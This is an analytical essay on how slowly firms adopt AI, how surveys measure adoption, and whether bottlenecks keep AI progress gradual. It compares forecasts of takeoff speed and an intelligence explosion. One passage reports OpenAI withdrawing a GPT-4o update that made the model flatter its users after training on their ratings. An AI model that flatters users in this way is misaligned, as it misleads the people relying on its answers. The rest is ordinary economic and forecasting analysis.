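The obstacles that keep company data from AI developers also slow companies' adoption of finished models. A model that can do a job in a test may take years to change how an organisation does that job. This delay affects wages and living standards, but it affects the speed of AI progress only if it leaves the labs with less money or less to learn from.

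### From a capable model to a changed routine

An employee can start using a chatbot within minutes, but an AI agent that processes a company's invoices needs connections to the accounting system, permission to read some records and approve some payments, and a log of its actions. Microsoft, which sells software for this, describes these connections and permissions as the layer that allows AI to scale. Cloud computing is usually part of that layer, but British figures from 2023 suggest that it is far from enough. *More than just plug and play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that 93% of firms that used AI also used cloud computing, but only 11% of cloud users used AI.

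New restrictions on access can disrupt even expert users, as OpenAI's researchers found when they had to rebuild their workflows in July 2026.

Organisations often have to change their routines to save much time with AI. Suppose an insurance claim takes one day of reading and writing and nine days of waiting for documents, a specialist's opinion and a manager's signature. An agent that reads and writes instantly saves only one day. To save more, the insurer could let the agent request every document on the first day and send only unusual claims to a manager. A large company may have no single routine to redesign. HBS AI Institute's *Why Your AI Strategy May Be Failing* describes a professional-services firm, active in more than 170 countries, whose "same" process had dozens of regional versions. Microsoft let its product teams pause feature work for three weeks to map their work from start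 to finish and try doing it differently with AI. It gives no figures for how much faster they became.

People also have to check the output, and this became a bottleneck even at Anthropic, which knows its model better than any customer does.

Outside software, a mistake can reach a customer and lead to a legal claim. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement fares. The sum was only a few hundred dollars, but the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answers. Euronews (2026) lists legal uncertainty, data privacy and a lack of expertise among the main barriers to adopting AI in the European Union's business survey. Among EU firms that considered AI and decided against it, 70.3% named a lack of skills as a reason, according to the website AI World.

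Training could fill that gap, but most firms have done little of it. In June 2026, only 11% of British businesses with at least ten employees told the Office for National Statistics that more than half their staff had received AI training.

### What the surveys count

The US Census Bureau sends its business survey to 200,000 firms every two weeks, and each firm answers once every twelve weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). The survey used to ask whether a firm had used AI in the past two weeks in "producing goods or services". The share that said yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

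In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in "any of its business functions", and the figure jumped to 17.3%. By early October 2026 it had reached 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The bureau then renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in its questions because of a presidential order, but this seems to have made little difference: the next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%. If the share kept rising at the past year's pace, half of US firms would use AI by late 2029.

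Firms have predicted their own adoption well over short periods. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that at the start of 2025 about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and that about the same share were using it by the end of June. Over 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and the Census Bureau measured 21.7% at the end of that period.

Other sources give very different totals:

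- The EU's statistics office found that 20.0% of businesses used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to data.europa.eu.
- Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia whether their firms used AI.
- The payments company Ramp counts how many of its customers pay for an AI product each month. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares its figures with those of other surveys.
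- Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, present the annual survey of the consultancy McKinsey. More than a third of the respondents work at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

| Survey | Sample | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, early October 2026 | Representative sample of employers | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
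| ONS, June 2026 | 38,637 businesses; share is for those with 10 or more staff | At least one AI technology from a list | 35% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | More than 85,000 businesses | A payment for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

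The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes most of the disagreement between adoption estimates to measurement. An executive can truthfully say that a firm uses AI if only one department does. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses pay for AI, but this figure seems to come from Ramp's customers, who are probably more open to new software than the average firm. Estimates are also higher when firms are weighted by employment. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18% of US firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but those firms employed 32% of the workforce covered.

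The surveys agree more closely on how little most firms use AI. Of the US firms that used it that winter, 57% did so in three or fewer business functions. In Britain, only 10% of firms that use AI use it extensively, or 3.5% of all firms with ten or more staff. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used AI an average of 1.5 hours a week, and that nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years.

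Most of these answers are about chatbots and similar tools, and agents may spread differently. In McKinsey's survey, the share of respondents who reported scaling up agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year at large organisations but stayed at 22% at smaller ones.

### Management and early adoption

Coyle and colleagues tested whether well-run firms adopt AI sooner. They used a British survey that scores firms from 0 to 1 on practices such as tracking performance figures, setting clear targets and promoting people on merit. They compared scores from 2020 with AI use in 2023, so the later AI use could not have caused the higher scores. The 2023 questionnaire defined AI as technology that learns from data and does tasks people usually do, and gave chatbots as an example. It asked whether the firm used AI in its "processes or methods".

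Half the firms said AI did not apply to their business. Coyle and colleagues excluded these, along with firms that were only testing AI or didn't know. The remaining 1,292 firms either used AI or considered it relevant but had not tried it.

Roughly a third of the firms in the comparison used AI. A firm with a perfect management score was about 26 percentage points more likely to use it than a similar firm with a score of zero, but real firms differ much less. A typical difference in score, 0.16, is associated with a difference of about 4 points in AI use. Management, productivity, size, age, industry and region together explain only about 2% of the variation in adoption.

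Tracking performance and setting targets were most clearly linked to AI use. Poquiz and Nguyen (2026) suggest in *Why AI is not just 'plug and play' for businesses* that AI projects involve several departments, which need to agree on who does what and by when. Among firms with several sites, those that let individual sites decide on new products were about 6 percentage points more likely to use AI. People close to the work may be better at spotting where AI can help, but these firms may also differ in other ways.

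The same management scores did not predict the use of robots, specialised software or specialised equipment. Coyle and colleagues conclude that AI makes unusual demands on an organisation, but they also consider a simpler explanation, that AI was new in 2023 and buyers had few experienced suppliers or peers to learn from. Specialised software was already in use at 70% of the firms. Robots are a fairer comparison because they were as rare as AI in the sample, at 8.5%, but they too are a much older technology. The study is good evidence that well-managed firms were somewhat quicker to adopt the AI of 2023, but it can't show whether management will matter as much for agents that can navigate a company's software on their own.

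### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

Factories were similarly slow to adopt electricity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David examined why electricity took so long to raise productivity. The first American power stations opened in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors still drove less than 5% of factory machinery. Their share reached half roughly two decades later.

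A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which brought only modest savings. Larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then place machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and move into lighter single-storey buildings. But this required new factories and engineers who knew how to design them, and owners were reluctant to scrap old plants that still made money. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, and David statistically linked about half of the acceleration to the growth in electric motors.

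In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe how such a delay appears in economic statistics. A firm that adopts a new technology spends working hours redesigning processes and training people. Official statistics count those hours as an input but mostly don't count the new processes as an output. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and grows too fast later.

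Suppose 100 people each produce one unit a day, and their firm assigns ten of them to redesign its processes. Output falls to 90 units and measured productivity drops by 10%, because the redesign work isn't counted as output. If the new processes later let the 100 people produce 120 units a day, measured productivity will be a third above its low point but only 20% above its starting level. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that counting this kind of investment related to computer hardware and software would have put US productivity in 2017 about 16% above the official level.

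The lack of measured gains from AI is consistent with the early part of a J-curve, but also with AI being of little use to most firms. The J-curve theory predicts that firms will spend heavily on reorganisation before the gains appear, so this spending is a better test. British firms that were using AI in 2023 had spent about four times as much on software in 2021 as other firms. However, they may have been larger, and the low rate of staff training suggests that most firms have hardly started to reorganise.

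The comparison with electricity is strongest for large, old organisations. A company with dozens of versions of one process resembles a factory full of drive shafts. Adding AI to each version saves a little, but redesigning the whole process could save much more. New firms, like new factories, can start with the better design.

The comparison is weaker as a guide to timing. Factories had to buy motors and put up buildings, whereas AI reaches firms through connections they already have and quickly gets cheaper. AI can also do some of the reorganising. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy some software because it could build its own with AI coding tools. But factory owners could plan around a fairly settled technology, while a company that redesigns its work around this year's models may have to do so again next year.

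The analogy also leaves out feedback. An electric motor couldn't design a better motor, but AI systems already do part of AI research.

### How fast AI products have spread

People have taken up AI far faster than factories took up electricity. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 800 million people used it every week. In mid-2026, 55% of working people in Britain used AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses reported using it. Part of this gap comes from use that employers don't know about. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, a British government survey of 3,500 businesses in 2025, interviewed the person responsible for technology and warns that such interviews miss AI that staff use unofficially. We would also expect a gap if integration work were the slow step in adoption, because a person can use a chatbot without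 doing any integration work.

OpenAI's annualised revenue (its recent sales pace projected over twelve months) has also grown quickly, from about $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion at the end of 2025 and about $50 billion in November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the last figure had not changed for two months, and that the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections. Anthropic calculates its revenue differently, as Pritchard (2026) notes in *OpenAI's Run Rate Is Flat at $50 Billion, WSJ Reports*, so the two companies' figures are not directly comparable.

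Two months without growth are weak evidence that adoption has stalled. In September 2025, a widely shared chart of Census data appeared to show AI use at large US firms falling from about 14% to 12%. Under the broader survey question, the share of such firms using AI then rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October. But revenue is also an imperfect measure of useful work. Benaich points out that a firm may pay for subscriptions its staff rarely use, and only 37% of McKinsey's respondents credited AI with any increase in profit.

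### Whether slow adoption slows the labs

Those who see AI as a "normal technology" expect its effects to take decades to spread. Slow adoption delays AI's effects on the economy. It can also slow the growth of capability if it reduces the revenue that labs spend on compute or the data they get from people using their models.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reported in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold between 2023 and 2025, and its computing capacity 9.5-fold. This doesn't prove that revenue drove the growth in compute, since a company with more chips can also serve more customers. Investors also often pay in advance, as they did for Anthropic's infrastructure plan, so expected revenue matters more than current revenue. Those expectations can change faster than adoption.

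A modest revenue shortfall would delay a lab only slightly. If OpenAI's revenue fell 20% short and it therefore bought 20% less compute than planned, but its compute still grew fourfold a year, it would reach each planned level of compute about two months late. A lasting halt in revenue growth would slow the lab far more, because its spending on new chips would probably stop growing too. This is the slowest case in the earlier estimates of compute growth.

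Such a halt would take time to affect research, because companies order chips and data centres long in advance. Faster adoption would not help much in the short run either, because while chip factories are sold out, extra revenue mainly raises prices or moves chips between buyers. It can even take compute away from research, as it did for Alibaba's Qwen team. Revenue therefore has a weak effect on capability over a few months but probably a strong one over several years.

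The link through data looks weaker. Data from users can improve a model at a narrow task. In September 2025 Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, said it keeps retraining the model that suggests the next edit on which suggestions users accept. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. But users can't always judge whether a longer piece of work is correct, and they may reward answers that merely please them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users, and said that training on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

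The most valuable records, those of skilled people at work, mostly stay inside companies. Under their 2025 terms, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trained on business customers' data by default, though both could use consumers' chats unless the user opted out. Gaining business customers therefore gives a lab little training data by default, so slow adoption is only a small handicap. Labs can also pay experts to build practice tasks for much less than they spend on chips. Slow adoption would be a larger handicap if AI could learn some skills, such as coordinating many projects, only through long experience in real organisations. Nobody has shown how much such experience would improve a model.

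Adoption inside the labs affects capability more directly than adoption elsewhere, and it has been much faster. By Anthropic's own measure, the share of its AI research and development led by Claude rose from almost none to about a quarter in six months, while the share of US firms using AI at all rose by about seven percentage points in eleven months. A lab's work is already digital, its staff know the models well, and it can change its own rules, although it still has review queues and security restrictions.

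Surveys of ordinary businesses are poor evidence of how soon AI will take over AI research, because a lab could automate most of its research while the typical firm still used AI for a few office tasks. Slow adoption could limit progress that depends on buying ever more chips. It would hinder a software-driven explosion much less, provided the lab could still pay for the chips it already had.

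## The argument for gradual progress and how its predictions have fared

People who expect bottlenecks to keep AI progress gradual usually rely on some version of the following argument:

- AI progress needs several inputs, such as ideas, experiments, data and time.
- AI can't speed up or multiply some of these inputs, at least not soon.
- The inputs are complements, so plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another.
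- Faster research therefore runs into a limit before progress becomes explosive.

The conclusion also requires the limit to be low. Forethought converts economists' estimates from other industries into limits of between about 2 and 100 times the present pace. At the top of that range, progress could still be explosive even if all three premises were true.

Few people who predict gradual progress rely on every premise of the argument, and their predictions differ. Some expect slow progress inside the labs, while others expect AI to affect the world slowly, however fast the labs progress.

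### Hanson and Christiano on slow takeoff

The economist Robin Hanson relies on the claim that progress needs many separate contributions. On the blog Overcoming Bias, he accepted that machines would probably become better than people at nearly all mental tasks, but doubted there would be a "local explosion", in which one project's machine outgrows the rest of the world. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his description of this scenario, in which a small team with few resources finds one big innovation in AI software, and the team and its AI then quickly find many more.

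Hanson told the research group AI Impacts that he thinks intelligence will improve through many small advances, as living organisms and industries do. Examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system could change his mind. The transformer may be one, since Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gains of 2012–2023 to the transformer and the Chinchilla rule. But its advantage grew over years as labs bought more chips. Google also published the design, so every lab could use it, and no single project gained a runaway lead from it.

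Anthropic has a similar view of how progress happens but draws a different conclusion. It argues that paradigm-shifting ideas in AI are years apart and that, in between, researchers scale something up, find what breaks and fix it. Claude is now good at this kind of work. If progress consists of many small steps, an AI that can take them easily can take a great many. So Hanson's premise supports gradual progress only if the steps also need something AI can't supply.

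Hanson expects growth to speed up eventually. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his forecast of a transition, probably caused by AI, that lasts roughly a decade. Afterwards the world economy might double every few months, compared with every fifteen years now.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that AI progress will be continuous because a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI is easier to build, so someone will build it first, and it will already transform the economy (Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*). This argument does not depend on inputs or complements being scarce.

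Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which is that world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows by about 3% a year and takes more than 20 years to double. To double in four years, it would have to grow by about 19% a year, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any past growth in the world economy. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-third chance.

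Davidson's earlier work makes a similar prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that, in his model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes clearly superhuman within another year. Progress in this model is gradual only in the sense that it has no sudden jumps.

### Erdil and Besiroglu on compute and broad automation

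Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who both worked at Epoch AI before co-founding Mechanize, put more weight on bottlenecks. In their 2023 review *Explosive growth from AI automation*, they found it plausible that AI could make the world economy grow about ten times faster if it can replace human labour broadly, but they thought regulation, production bottlenecks and other obstacles ruled out high confidence.

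In 2025 Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that research contributes less to economic growth than many people assume. They also argued that a researcher's job requires so many skills that an AI able to do all of it could already do many other jobs. On this view, a feedback loop inside the labs would soon run short of compute, but growth may still become explosive later, once AI workers across the economy are also building more chips and power stations.

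Their argument about the labs therefore depends on both a fixed supply of compute and strong complementarity, and the evidence for the second is mixed. Their argument about jobs depends on research being among the last kinds of work that AI takes over. Recent evidence suggests otherwise, because Claude's share of Anthropic's research has grown much faster than the use of AI in ordinary firms. Still, leading a quarter of a lab's research tasks is much less than doing a researcher's whole job.

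### AI as Normal Technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus mainly on what happens outside the labs. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes new methods, the applications that developers build with them, adoption by users, and the slower diffusion in which organisations and laws change. Each stage has its own speed limit. The essay gives the example of a hospital tool that the software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals.

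Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades because they assume it can't speed up some steps, such as real-world testing and changing how people work. Fast progress on benchmarks does not contradict this forecast, because it concerns only the first stage, improving AI's capabilities.

Even Anthropic, which expects rapid progress in the labs, accepts much of this. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to secure important software, Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and the bottleneck shifted from finding flaws to patching them. Anthropic also points out that greater intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Chan and colleagues likewise say that superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology as a whole, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

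| Position | What the argument depends on | What should stay gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Progress needs many small innovations from many places | The lead of any single project |
| Christiano | Weaker AI comes first and is already very useful | The acceleration of world output |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Compute and research labour are complements | Progress from better software alone |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI can't hurry testing, institutions and habits | Effects on the economy and society |

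### The reply that feedback can outrun diminishing returns

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, accept that ideas get harder to find but argue that a growing AI workforce could more than make up for it. They illustrate this with a model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two AI researchers.

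If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by 50% with each doubling, every doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

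Progress accelerates only if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two. Eth and Davidson cite Epoch AI's estimates of the returns to research effort for several kinds of software, where a value above 1 means acceleration. The central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition, 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems and 0.8 for computer chess. The range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4.

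They also point out that slowing progress can still be fast. Suppose the first doubling takes a month and the returns are 0.7, so each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last. Five doublings, which make the software 32 times better, then take about 300 days. Gradualists therefore have to show both that progress will start slowly and that it will slow down.

The paper-writing model is a response to the objection about diminishing returns but not to the one about compute, because the researchers in it never need to run an experiment. Eth and Davidson reply to the compute objection that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs.

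### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built several of the gradualists' premises into its forecasts. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) predicts a much later start.

The new model has three stages. First, AI automates coding, which speeds up the preparation of experiments. Next, it acquires research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. Finally, once AI is better than the best human researchers, it improves itself without them. Coding labour and experiment compute are slight complements in the model, so faster coding helps less and less as compute becomes the bottleneck.

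With the median values of one of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, the new model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031. One version of the older model had predicted January 2027. A superhuman coder would have the effect of making all of a company's programmers as good as its best one, 30 times faster and 30 times as numerous. The changes that caused the five-year delay were:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
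|---|---|
| New estimates, mainly of how fast AI's task length grows | 1 year |
| Less acceleration from AI before it reaches this level, including diminishing returns | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute as a separate input | 1 year |

Bottlenecks account for much of the delay, but some of the two-year item came from correcting a mistake in how the old model filled in the speed-ups between present AI and a superhuman coder. The table shows how much such assumptions can change a forecast, but it is not independent evidence that the bottlenecks are this strong, because the forecasters say many of the model's values are intuitive guesses.

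The same assumptions also make the later stages less explosive. In the median case, improvements in research taste alone can't sustain an acceleration, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of the simulations the doublings get faster. Even with limited compute and diminishing returns, the model gives a 26% chance, using Lifland's values, that superintelligence arrives within a year of AI that fully automates coding. Lifland's own estimate is higher, at 30%, partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy.

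The group has since revised its forecasts in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median dates for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work about a year and a half earlier. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) accounted for the time labs need to train models with newly found algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. One of the forecasters, Brendan, also gives a 25% chance that unknown steps that have to happen in order will stretch the takeoff to at least six months.

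The August update also includes a simpler forecast based on how much AI speeds up coding. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at leading companies twice as fast, and that this gain, measured as the speed-up minus one, doubles every five months. Full automation of coding would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so coding would be fully automated around spring 2028. This calculation assumes that no new bottleneck slows the trend, and the twofold starting estimate relies partly on staff surveys.

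METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reaches a similar result with fewer assumptions. If compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035, even without full automation. The date of 99% automation depends most on how quickly AI takes over tasks and how steeply returns diminish. Because the model assumes that compute keeps growing, it does not show what AI research could achieve with a fixed supply of compute.

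### How Chan and colleagues weigh the frictions

Chan and colleagues identify four bottlenecks that could prevent an explosion: diminishing returns, limited compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as training runs. They conclude that AI could overcome all of them, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

It is strongest on diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates from three fields of AI, which put the returns to research effort between 1.2 and 1.9. If returns stayed at that level after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. That second condition assumes that the other premises of the gradualist argument are false. The same estimates fall below 1 with Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed compute.

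They call the evidence on compute mixed, because nobody knows whether useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They consider data less of a constraint in AI research than in fields such as biology.

Chan and colleagues have only indirect evidence on tasks that are hard to automate. It comes from a model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues that covers both hardware and software research. Nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they would slow progress. On training runs and other slow processes, Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence.

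This assessment makes a good case that an explosion is possible but doesn't show that one is likely. Eth, Davidson and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic are among the co-authors, so it is not an independent check on Forethought's reply. They extrapolate recent trends to predict that by mid-2028 AI will complete AI research projects that take people months. If that happened by then, it would weaken the claim that AI can't take over the hard tasks soon, but it wouldn't settle the dispute about compute.

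### Forecasts of capability

Most forecasts of the past two years underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the predictions of several groups with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

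| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, August 2025: best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters on Todd's panel: length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
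| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, and Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem by the end of 2027.

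In early 2022 Christiano also gave an 8% chance that AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, his opponent in the takeoff debate, gave at least 16%. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 with 35 of 42 points. Both had considered this unlikely, and the result favours Yudkowsky only by a factor of about two, the ratio of their probabilities.

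Some forecasts were close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On a test of computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The forecasters badly underestimated the score on only one test, which covered cybersecurity. They were predicting a year or so ahead at most, which may be why they did better than the people who tried to predict results for the end of 2026.

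The optimists' failed predictions were mostly about changes in the world. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), an anonymous site that grades prominent predictions, had settled five by August. The only correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence can't establish a general success rate.

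The fourth failure was Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026, so the forecast was too early even for Amodei's own company, but not by many years. This fits Todd's rule of thumb that what company leaders expect within six months takes six to eighteen months.

### Forecasts of a takeoff

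Far fewer predictions about the takeoff itself can be checked yet. AI 2027 is the most detailed fast-takeoff scenario. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed, depending on which measures it used and how it combined them. Some measures were ahead of schedule. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

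The speed-up of AI research was well behind the other measures, partly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when they wrote the scenario. Even so, this measure is the most relevant to the bottleneck dispute, and it gives the gradualists some support that is not visible in the overall figure of 70–90%. The scenario also included China's government bringing the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, which apparently did not happen.

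Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, a prominent accelerationist forecast that can soon be tested. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes a more precise definition of powerful AI and gives the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

The gradualists' predictions are harder to grade because most have distant dates or none. In 2025 Erdil gave a median date of around 2045 for AI that can do all remote work. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, but it sets no deadline. Christiano's test has not begun because world output is far from doubling in four years.

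Predictions of slow economic effects have largely held up so far. Todd reports that AI has had no large effect on output or employment, as most forecasters predicted, although people use it somewhat more than forecasters expected. The median forecast was that AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Two years of small effects are consistent with the early stages of either a process lasting decades or a fast takeoff that begins inside the labs.

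### The recent pace of capability growth

Many forecasts were too low because progress sped up in 2024 and stayed fast. Epoch AI used its Epoch Capabilities Index to analyse 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. A trend in the best score that changes slope once, in April 2024, fitted better than a single straight trend. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before that date and 15 points a year after it.

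The size and date of the change are uncertain, because only 17 models set a new record during the period. The 90% confidence interval for the acceleration runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the change could have come at any time between March 2023 and August 2024. Epoch AI did not test a smoothly accelerating curve, so the data don't show whether progress jumped once or sped up continuously. METR's measure of task length independently shows a 40% acceleration around October 2024. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time of task length at about four months, down from seven months.

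The change roughly coincides with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with more spending on reinforcement learning. Kokotajlo suggested in December 2025 that the change might be a one-off. Labs had used little of their training compute for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that share quickly for a while. A share that starts at 2% and triples every year passes half of the total in the third year, after which it can't double. Progress should then return towards its earlier pace.

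Kokotajlo thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. No slowdown had appeared by August 2026, when the AI Futures Project still put the index's growth at 15 points a year. Anthropic's models have improved even faster since October 2025. The one-off explanation may still be right, but its prediction was wrong for the first of those two years.

Forecasts were also low because inputs grew faster than expected. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that Davidson's older model originally predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed. Updating the model with the newer figures moves its forecast to the late 2020s or early 2030s, about ten years earlier, with no change to its assumptions about bottlenecks.

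### Which observations would refute the argument

The bottleneck argument predicts rapid progress when all the inputs grow. In the CES function, if a lab triples both its researchers and its experiment compute, research effort triples regardless of the elasticity of substitution. Staff and compute have both grown quickly for a decade, so the high scores of 2026 refute low forecasts of capability but are weak evidence about whether the inputs can replace each other.

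The difference appears once AI labour grows much faster than compute. Suppose a lab triples its compute in a year while AI raises its research labour 300-fold. With equal starting weights, research effort rises about 12-fold if the elasticity is 0.71 and 30-fold if it is 1.

The clearest refutation would therefore come from a lab whose experiment compute stayed flat while its AI workforce grew. Under the same assumptions, an elasticity of 0.71 limits the speed-up to 5.7 times, so if the lab's algorithms improved more than six times as fast as before, that would rule out this value. The faster pace would also have to last, because a lab might first use up a stock of easy improvements. Anthropic's roughly twofold acceleration is too small to settle the question, and its research compute probably grew at the same time.

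No lab will hold its compute flat to test whether AI labour can replace it, but slower growth in the supply of chips could provide a similar test. If labs run many more agents each year and algorithms improve faster while compute growth slows, the premise that compute is an irreplaceable complement will be hard to defend. If algorithmic progress slows along with the growth in chip supply, despite the extra agents, the hope that AI labour can replace compute will look doubtful. Outsiders could recognise either result only if labs published how they divide their compute.

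Other versions of the argument need other tests. The claim that training time limits progress would fail if each generation of AI produced a much better successor in weeks instead of months. A large rise in productivity across many industries within a few years would refute *AI as Normal Technology*, but nothing that happens inside a lab could.

Christiano's prediction would fail if world output doubled in one year without first doubling over a four-year period. Slow adoption could make that more likely. If firms changed little while AI in the labs became far more capable, the economy might go straight from ordinary to explosive growth once the obstacles to adoption disappeared. If the obstacles remained, output would never double in a year, and the prediction would be neither confirmed nor refuted.
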